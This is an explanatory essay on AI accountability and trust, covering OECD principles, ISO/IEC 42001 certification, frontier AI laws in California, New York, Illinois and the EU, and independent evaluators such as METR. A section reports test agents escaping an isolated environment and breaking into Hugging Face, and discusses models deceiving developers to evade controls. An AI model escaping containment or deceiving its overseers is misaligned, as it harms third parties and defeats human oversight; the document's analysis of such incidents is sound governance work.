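### Accountable for what, and to whom

The OECD's accountability principle makes AI actors responsible for the "proper functioning" of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. Proper functioning alone would be a weak standard, because an employer could say that a hiring tool works properly if it halves the amount its recruiters have to read. The other principles include fairness and non-discrimination, so a tool that marks down mothers for career gaps falls short of them even if it runs well.

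The reference to roles is harder to apply, because the OECD does not explain how to divide the blame between the vendor, which produced the low scores, and the employer, which chose the cut-off. It asks AI actors to co-operate with suppliers and users in dealing with risks, which the two companies might do by fixing the tool or by agreeing on a statement.

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains why the principle is named for accountability rather than responsibility or liability. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and liability generally refers to adverse legal consequences. Accountability, as the OECD uses it, implies an expectation that guides an organisation's conduct and allows the organisation to explain its reasons. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one in future.

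Unlike Mark Bovens's definition, this leaves out the forum, which could pass judgement or impose a penalty. Suppose the employer discovers the problem with career gaps, records how it happened and has the vendor correct the tool. It has explained its decisions and improved the next outcome, so it seems accountable in the OECD's sense, even though it never wrote to the women it had already rejected. The OECD mentions "conducting or allowing auditing where justified" as one way to demonstrate accountability, but does not specify who decides whether an audit is justified.

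The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. The revision of May 2024 was broader:

- AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- Their safeguards should cover misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose.
- People should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.
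- The OECD clarified what information AI actors should disclose, and added references to responsible business conduct and environmental sustainability.
- It moved the text on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle and expanded it.

The provision on unintended uses could matter in the screening case. If the vendor sold its scores as a way to decide which applications to read first, and the employer used them to decide which to read at all, both companies should have had safeguards against that use. Moving traceability and risk management also put more focus on organisations by making them accountable for keeping records and managing risks, but it did not add anyone they have to answer to.

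### Companies describing themselves

A later example of this approach is the G7's voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, agreed in 2023 and known as the Hiroshima code after the summit where the work began. It lists 11 actions, including identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. The resulting evidence is companies' own descriptions of how they follow the code, which the OECD collects and publishes through a reporting framework it launched in February 2025.

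At the launch, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann described the aim as "ultimately building trust in AI systems" (OECD, 2025). But the reports are mostly about companies. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 and found that 13 described company-wide practices, ten covered both these practices and particular models, and one was mainly about models.

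Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation attests that the answers in its report are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. They may remove an organisation from the list if it gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Staff do not look for such cases, so a journalist, a researcher or an employee would probably have to discover them. On its page of published reports, the OECD says that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

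Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and hard to verify. This was partly because many of the questionnaire's 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could reply that it had privacy policies without describing them. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from ones they were planning or testing. They described safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail, referring readers to their own published documents.

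The reports can still be useful. Bogen and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed people inside and outside the participating companies, and found that writing a report can help a company see who is responsible for what and where its procedures have gaps. Business customers can use the answers to question suppliers. The recommendation that would help outsiders most is that companies disclose whether an independent auditor has checked any part of a report, who the auditor was and what they found.

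In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, which distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers. The vendor and the employer could now each answer the questions for its role. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea have each reported twice. More organisations evidently find reporting worthwhile, but the OECD still does not verify the reports.

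### Whose expectations count

ISO and IEC include verification in their definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A group advising their joint committee on information technology proposed this wording in 2019, according to the committee's history of the work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The definition appears in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthiness in AI (ISO/IEC, 2020), and in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC, 2022) that became a European standard in 2023 without modification.

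According to a note in the technical report, "trustworthy" can describe products, services, technology and data and, "in the context of governance", organisations. The screening tool and its vendor can therefore each be trustworthy if they meet expectations and somebody can check that they do. Good will and motives are irrelevant to this definition, so it avoids the argument over whether a machine can have them.

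The definition depends heavily on the word "expectations". Under it, Katherine Hawley's colleague with the extra lunch would become less trustworthy on the day she brought none, because somebody expected leftovers. Unlike Hawley, ISO and IEC do not require a commitment. Nor do they distinguish, as Kelp and Simion do, between predicting something and being entitled to it. An applicant who has read about biased hiring software may predict that it will treat her unfairly. If it does, the software has met her expectation, and her test results would verify that. The definition makes sense only if "expectations" means what people are entitled to expect, and someone then has to decide what that is.

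ISO/IEC defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect or be affected by a decision or activity, or who believes that it affects them. The applicant qualifies, but so do the employer, which expects to save its recruiters' time, and the vendor's investors, who expect sales. The definition does not rank these expectations, and setting levels of trustworthiness was outside the technical report's scope.

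In practice, the requirement for verification may determine whose expectations take priority. An engineer can check an expectation only after somebody has turned it into a requirement. The employer can do that in its contract with the vendor, but the applicant has no such contract. Her expectation could be just as testable, for example that a career gap should not lower a score unless it affects how well someone would do the job. Unless a law or a conscientious designer makes that a requirement, the tool may pass every check without anyone considering it.

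The people who write the vocabulary have a similar problem of representation. The joint committee's working group on trustworthiness has 124 members, registered through the national standards bodies of 20 countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists the European Commission, the World Economic Forum and technical committees among the group's outside contacts, but no consumer organisation or trade union. National bodies may send experts from such organisations, so their views may still be represented. In 2026 the group's general standard on the concepts of trustworthiness was still a draft.

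"Accountability" has an even more technical meaning in the 2020 report. It is a property ensuring that the actions of an entity "may be traced uniquely to that entity". An entity is any concrete or abstract thing of interest, so a screening tool with good logs has accountability even if nobody will answer for its scores. The word has a different meaning in other ISO and IEC documents. A note quoted in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* describes accountability as being accountable for something to another person or entity, which is much closer to Bovens's meaning.

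### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which ISO describes as the first international standard for an AI management system. An AI management system is an organisation's policies and objectives for AI, and the processes by which it pursues them. The company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standard also lists specific measures for managing AI, called controls, and the company records which of them it applies in a "statement of applicability".

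The certificate therefore covers how the vendor runs its AI work, but it does not cover the screening tool or show that anyone has tested it.

The organisation also decides which of its parts to submit for certification. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's concept of an organisation as quite flexible when it addresses whether a company can certify only one department. A vendor's certificate might cover the team that makes customer service chatbots but not the team that makes hiring tools, so the employer should check the scope before relying on the certificate.

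### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, issued in July 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems by setting specific standards of competence for the staff of those that certify AI management. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that these standards were set because selling such certificates is a new business.

Several rules in ISO/IEC (2025) protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not outsource the certification work, advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, as long as it does not recommend a particular solution.

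Auditors need university-level education or training, at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and previous experience of auditing management systems. The team leader should have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information security management can count instead. This is practical while there are few experienced auditors, but the leader of an early audit may know much more about information security than about AI problems such as bias.

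As a group, the auditors have to know about bias, data quality and impact assessment. They also have to be able to trace signs of incidents with "serious negative effects on affected persons" back to the part of the management system that failed. This provision bears most directly on the applicant. An auditor could trace a complaint about career gaps to a missing step in the vendor's testing, if the vendor had received and kept the complaint.

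Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier needs that material to audit the management system properly, it cannot go ahead until the client gives access. Otherwise, it may issue a certificate without seeing the tool's code or data.

The certifier must state on the certificate that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The certifier must also have insurance or equivalent cover for its own failings, which ISO/IEC stresses is "not product liability". This cover is not meant to compensate someone harmed by a fault in the screening tool.

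### From the applicant to the accreditation body

The employer probably cannot judge whether a certifier is competent, so it looks for an accredited one. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and COFRAC in France, assess certifiers, and ISO/IEC (2025) lists these bodies among the intended users of ISO/IEC 42006. The table shows the evidence at each step of the chain, assuming the vendor has an accredited certificate.

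| Link in the chain | Evidence that passes along it | How the career-gap problem could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant and employer | A rejection, and perhaps a notice that the employer uses AI | She sees no test results and may not know that a certificate exists |
| Employer and vendor | The certificate, instructions for the tool, and any test results the contract calls for | The employer may treat the certificate as a test of the tool |
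| Vendor and certifier | Policies, risk assessments, audit records and sometimes code or data | The auditors check the vendor's procedures, which may never mention career gaps |
| Certifier and accreditation body | Auditors' qualifications and records of how they work | The accreditation body checks the certifier and may never look at this vendor |

Each organisation checks something different. The vendor tests the tool that scores applications, the certifier audits the vendor's procedures, and the accreditation body assesses the certifier. All three could do their jobs properly while the tool kept giving mothers low scores, because only the vendor has to look at those scores.

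The vendor pays for its own audit, which creates the same conflict of interest that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt worried about with notified bodies. The ban on consulting does not remove this conflict, and the accreditation body is the main check on it.

A valid certificate gives an employer good evidence that the vendor had a working management system, within the stated scope, when the auditors visited. It does not report the tool's accuracy, compare men's and women's scores, or cover how the employer uses the tool. The vendor also cannot use it to claim a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because only harmonised standards provide that.

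### Certifying the company or the tool

There is still a good argument for certifying organisations. Under the general rules for management systems, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. A vendor that retrained its tool every quarter would release about a dozen versions in that time. A certificate for the first version would soon be out of date, but a procedure requiring the vendor to compare the tool's results for applicants with and without career gaps before each release would cover every version.

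Certifying the organisation also covers conduct that no test of the software can reveal. ISO/IEC 42001 applies both to companies that make AI and to those that use it, so the employer could seek its own certificate. The auditors might then ask who approved the cut-off and whether anyone considered the people who fell below it.

The argument against relying on certification is that a company can faithfully follow poor procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on acceptable differences between groups, and the vendor largely decides what to test for. If the vendor never thought to test for career gaps, the auditors might notice the omission, but their job is to assess the management system. They could reasonably find that it works and certify the vendor, even though it had consistently tested for the wrong things.

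The warning against product labelling is on the certificate, which few people read, but the vendor can put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its home page next to a picture of the tool. In the experiments with MyJob, a label alone made people trust a hiring system more. ISO/IEC makes a modest claim for its rules on certifiers, listing "greater trust in AIMS [AI management system] certification results" among their benefits. Buyers may not notice that trusting a certificate is different from trusting a tool.

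An employer can use both kinds of evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a separate scheme for certifying products to take account of a management certificate, to avoid repeating tests. Even without such a scheme, the employer could buy only from certified vendors and also demand test results for each new version, including a comparison by career gap. The certificate would make it more likely that the vendor had run the tests competently, and the results would show how each version performed.

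### Answers to the four questions

The OECD uses the word "trustworthy" to describe AI. ISO and IEC allow it to describe a product or an organisation, but certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the organisation's management system.

The OECD gives duties to AI actors, including both the vendor and the employer, and asks governments to support them with policy. A company takes on the duties in ISO/IEC 42001 by choosing to follow the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 adds duties for the certifier.

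The OECD relies on records, explanations and audits where justified as evidence, while the Hiroshima framework relies on what companies write about themselves. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stronger evidence because it involves an outside audit, but it is evidence about procedures.

The OECD expects the vendor and the employer to be accountable when the hiring tool fails, but it doesn't say to whom. Under the ISO scheme, the vendor answers to its certifier, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the certifier answers to its accreditation body. The applicant could complain to any of them if she found out who they were, but none of them has to give her a new decision on her application.

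## Laws on frontier AI developers

ISO certification and NIST's framework are voluntary, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now impose legal duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers in the American states call these companies frontier developers. Their laws require a developer to publish how it will handle the most serious risks, do what it has published, and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. They rarely describe a model as trustworthy.

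### "Trust but verify"

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on large AI models and asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by Inside Global Tech (2025), the report describes frontier models as the "most capable" general-purpose models, which take a lot of data and computing power to produce and can run many applications. The screening tool might be one of those applications.

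The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) based its principles on "an ethos of trust but verify". Close checking leaves little room for trust, so the phrase makes more sense if the trust and the checking concern different things. A state may trust a developer to work out how to test its models, since the developer knows far more about them, and still check that the tests took place.

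The group recommended more disclosure, third-party assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) three months later, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the law adopts key elements of the group's report. However, SB 53 does not require third-party assessment, so it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say.

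### The duties compared

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the main duties, which are to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

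New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally differed more from California's law. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also created an office that oversees the law and can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

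New York dropped its proposed audit requirement, but Illinois adopted one in July 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, mostly follows the other two states' laws but adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins, neither of the other states has an equivalent requirement.

In the EU, the AI Act sets these duties separately from its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company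 that does not sign must show in another way that it complies.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the Commission's AI Office; public summary only where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
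| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on critical risks; anonymous internal channel | Nothing beyond general labour law | Protection and confidential channels | General EU whistleblower law |
| Outside check | Voluntary; developer discloses whether it used one | Voluntary; developer discloses whether it used one | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
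| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The laws differ most in their fines. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states would cost it no more than $1 million. An American developer probably has more to fear from the publicity or a court order than from a state fine.

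### Holding a developer to its own words

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The company must therefore follow the framework as well as publish it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the company does not follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

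Suppose a developer's published framework says that two separate teams will test its safeguards before it releases any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Releasing such a model after only one team's tests would then break the law, even though legislators never asked for two teams. Legislators do not have to know how many teams are enough, which helps when the technology changes faster than they can amend a statute.

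In Katherine Hawley's terms, the developer has made a definite commitment, so people can trust or distrust it to keep that commitment. People who can't judge the model can ask a simpler question, whether the company did what it promised, but they can't answer it without seeing the test records. Their trust therefore moves from the model to the promise, and then to whoever checks the promise. In California that is mainly the attorney general. In Illinois it will also be an audit firm, and in the EU it is the AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model.

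The whistleblower rules are important because an employee on the safety team may know both what the developer promised in its framework and what it actually did, and the attorney general may have no other way to find out.

The weakness is that a developer can promise very little, which its lawyers are likely to prefer. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not specify how strict the framework must be on them. A developer can also loosen its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

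Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a disclosure law can address catastrophic risk at all. The think tank Brookings presents the case that structured transparency now can supply the evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

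From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the reports will be anonymised, so legislators could learn which kinds of failure are common, but a customer choosing between two developers could not learn which one had failed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later published technical reports on it. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

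California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo, 2026). Even if philosophers conclude that an AI agent can betray people, a court can order only the company, not the agent, to change its conduct.

As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which endangered people and made the company a public nuisance under state law. He also alleges that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI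 lab has identified, and that since July it has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

The second allegation relies on the same idea as SB 53, that a company should answer for what it says about its own safety. But California could have brought either claim without SB 53, because the laws on public nuisance and deception are much older than any law on AI. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". If so, a law that relies on developers to report incidents needs a definition of "incident" that covers them.

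The current definition does not clearly cover the incident with OpenAI's agents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces New York's version, and California's is nearly the same. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, which did not happen here. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were in a test, though probably not one designed to make them deceive OpenAI. A cautious developer would report such a case, but one that was reluctant to do so could argue that the law does not require it. The EU's Code is clearer because it names serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days.

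Britain has no comparable law. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements applied to incidents like this one and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in, and METR could investigate because OpenAI gave it the material. Outsiders got a good deal of evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and that a careful reader's interpretation of the report "is about as good as mine". Readers were much less able to judge METR's next large investigation for themselves.

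### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative if it had said "about two".

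The difference matters because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to notice a dangerous model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have made that criticism with much confidence.

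METR's main study took place between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

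Readers could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and describe which findings depended on the redacted material. According to Brinsa, METR noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

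Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team was not unanimous, so another honest and able assessor could have read the same documents and reached a different figure. When auditors count missiles, readers have to trust only their eyesight and honesty, but METR was assessing a scientific question that Anthropic's researchers have not settled among themselves.

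Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, tried to get around the problem by asking Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) answered the same day, under the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument seems right as far as it goes. The risk that competitors will learn something is a good reason not to publish the report, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that agrees to keep it secret, unless Anthropic doubts that the committee can.

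No law had required Anthropic to admit METR. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so a state could at least obtain the originals later.

### Can an invited assessor be independent?

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can therefore see more than the public and report their conclusions. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

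*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which the companies would otherwise sell. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank cannot do this with its supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mentioned as a precedent.

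Some of this is overstated. Gyges also suspects that grant money reached METR through an intermediary by tacit agreement, but concedes that this can't be proved. METR's published work is better evidence of how it behaves, and it has criticised Anthropic openly. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. The review was in May, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access.

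The terms of METR's reviews have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so.

None of this answers the point about the bank supervisor. A developer that tolerates criticism of a survey may not tolerate a finding that would delay its next model by a year, and METR's staff know that they have access only with the developer's permission. The record so far makes METR's published conclusions more credible, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will give METR access again.

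Illinois addresses that part of the problem by requiring large developers to have an auditor from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer hires the auditor. This creates the same conflict of interest as when companies pay for ISO certificates, because the developer can pick a lenient auditor. The state could avoid this by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

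Cotra thinks the discussion of auditing is premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. An auditor could confirm that a company "monitors its models for signs of deception" without learning whether the monitoring works. She would rather developers and outside investigators published much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists could form their own views and tell demanding evaluators from friendly ones. By that standard, METR's Hugging Face investigation did well and its November assessment did badly, because the developer allowed METR to publish more in the first case.

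### What the laws leave out of the hiring case

The vendor of the screening tool is probably not a frontier developer, and the employer certainly isn't. The vendor may have built its tool on another company's frontier model, and the rejected applicant is even less likely to know that company's name. The company has duties under these laws, but they have little to do with her.

The American frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as the risk that a single incident involving particular dangers, such as weapons or cyberattacks, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped reject every mother in Illinois would fall far short of this definition, so the developer would have no incident to report and its auditor could truthfully find full compliance. Even if the developer did break the Illinois law, the applicant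 could not sue under it because, as Carahsoft notes in its summary, only the attorney general can enforce it.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a little more relevant to the applicant. The developer has to tell the vendor what its model can and cannot do, and a conscientious vendor could use that information when it tests how its product treats career gaps, but the applicant has no right to see it. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories should also consider large-scale threats to fundamental rights, which might in theory include discrimination by thousands of employers using the same model, but not recruitment by a single employer.

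These laws address dangers that an employer can neither cause nor prevent, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the laws. Discrimination law already covers hiring, and the AI Act's duties for hiring tools are due to apply from December 2027. The risk is that people will assume the frontier laws also cover hiring. An employer could accurately say that its screening software runs on a model from a developer that publishes its safety framework, reports its incidents and submits to an annual audit, but that framework would contain nothing about the employer's cut-off.

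## Whether "trustworthy AI" hides who is accountable

Metzinger and Ryan objected to "trustworthy AI" because they think machines cannot be trustworthy. Other critics are more concerned with whom the phrase protects than with whether it makes sense. If people get used to asking whether a tool deserves trust, they may forget to ask who is accountable when it does harm. The rejected applicant might then argue about the quality of the software and overlook the vendor and the employer, who could explain her rejection or compensate her for it.

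### The case against the phrase

In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues that AI is not something people can trust. The piece appeared a month before the European expert group published its draft guidelines. Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party cannot be certain what the other will do but believes its promises. In her view, AI cannot be a peer because it is a set of techniques for building software. We also have no need to trust a system, since we can measure how likely it is to do its task. Her main concern is being able to hold the people behind a system to account when it causes damage.

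Companies may reply that AI is too complex or too autonomous for them to be held accountable for it. Bryson points out that banks and governments are made up of people, whose brains are far harder to inspect than any software, and that societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. She wants software developers to log who wrote the code and which data they used, to test the product before release and to monitor it afterwards. If the product causes damage, she thinks they should be liable unless they can prove they took this care.

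She also insists that nobody should treat an AI system as legally responsible. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and no one knows how to build software that suffers in that way. An AI system with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company", because its owners could shift blame onto something that has nothing to lose.

Bryson's model of accountable AI is the driverless car. After every fatal crash, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted. Hiring errors are harder to notice than crashes, because a wrongly rejected applicant looks just like a rightly rejected one. The screening tool may keep perfect logs that no one has any reason to open. In *Posts in 2018*, a page on her website, Bryson says that building AI for accountability would give us "certain knowledge of who's at fault", so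 we wouldn't need trust. That goes too far, since the applicant would still have to trust whoever kept the logs.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, share Bryson's worry but want more trust between people rather than less need for it. They draw on relational ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, trusting someone means entering a relationship that carries duties of honesty, commitment and respect. They argue that designing "trustworthy" products moves trust from people to technical artefacts, which can obscure the moral responsibility of the people and institutions involved. They prefer to speak of trust in relationships that AI mediates. The applicant has an indirect relationship of this kind with the engineers who built the tool and the manager who set the cut-off.

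The argument that emerges from the two works has four steps:

1. Only people and organisations can explain a harm, pay for it, or behave better for fear of a penalty.
2. "Trustworthy AI" credits software with a quality that we normally look for in people and organisations.
3. Those who hear the phrase judge the software and pay less attention to whoever is behind it.
4. Developers and deployers can then avoid answering for harm more easily.

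It is hard to deny that only people and organisations can pay compensation. But the claim that the phrase "trustworthy AI" draws attention away from them is psychological, and neither work tests it. The nearest evidence is Dorsch and Deroy's experiment, in which calling AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" did not lead people to blame it more. The experiment was one short reading exercise and cannot settle the matter, but the critics have no better evidence for their claim.

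Companies might exploit the phrase "trustworthy AI" even if it doesn't confuse anyone. Technology and Society's *AI vs "AI"* complains that those who market AI as trustworthy also say that its creators can't control it once it is released. A vendor that takes credit when its tool behaves well should also accept responsibility when it doesn't.

Angel makes a historical version of the argument in *The Legal Life of Trust*, which traces how the use of "trust" has changed in technology regulation. Privacy scholars wanted companies that hold personal data to owe their users duties like those of a trustee, and online platforms had "Trust & Safety" teams. Both uses referred to an organisation that a court could identify. Only with AI did policymakers apply the word to the product. Angel thinks this makes it easy to overlook power. For example, a test of the screening tool's accuracy would not show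 that one vendor screens applicants for every large employer in a region. However, she doesn't simply want to return to the earlier usage, because critics of the privacy work said it gave powerful companies a respectability they had not earned.

### Who answers to the applicant in law

Calling a tool trustworthy does not seem to hide who is accountable. When the applicant searches the law, she finds somebody accountable quite quickly, but she has trouble making them pay.

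Her best claim is under discrimination law. EU rules on equal treatment at work prohibit criteria that look neutral but put women at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. Marking people down for career gaps fits that description well, whether a person or software does it. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

Those facts are hard to establish because one rejection proves very little, and the employer and the vendor hold everyone else's scores. In 2012, in a case brought by the software developer Galina Meister, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose any information may count against it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, add that AI can discriminate through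 data that nobody would think to suspect, and that people who don't notice discrimination don't go to court over it. Even if the applicant wins, national law may cap her compensation if the employer proves that its refusal to consider her application was the only harm she suffered.

Data protection law gives her another claim against the employer. Laux (2023) explains in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that people in the EU have a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, unless they consent or another exception applies. Some lawyers fear that a company could escape this rule by having an employee rubber-stamp the result, though European data protection authorities have said that the oversight must be more than "a token gesture". No recruiter opened the applicant's file, so she can argue that software alone rejected her.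 Her position would be weaker if somebody had glanced at each low score and clicked "reject".

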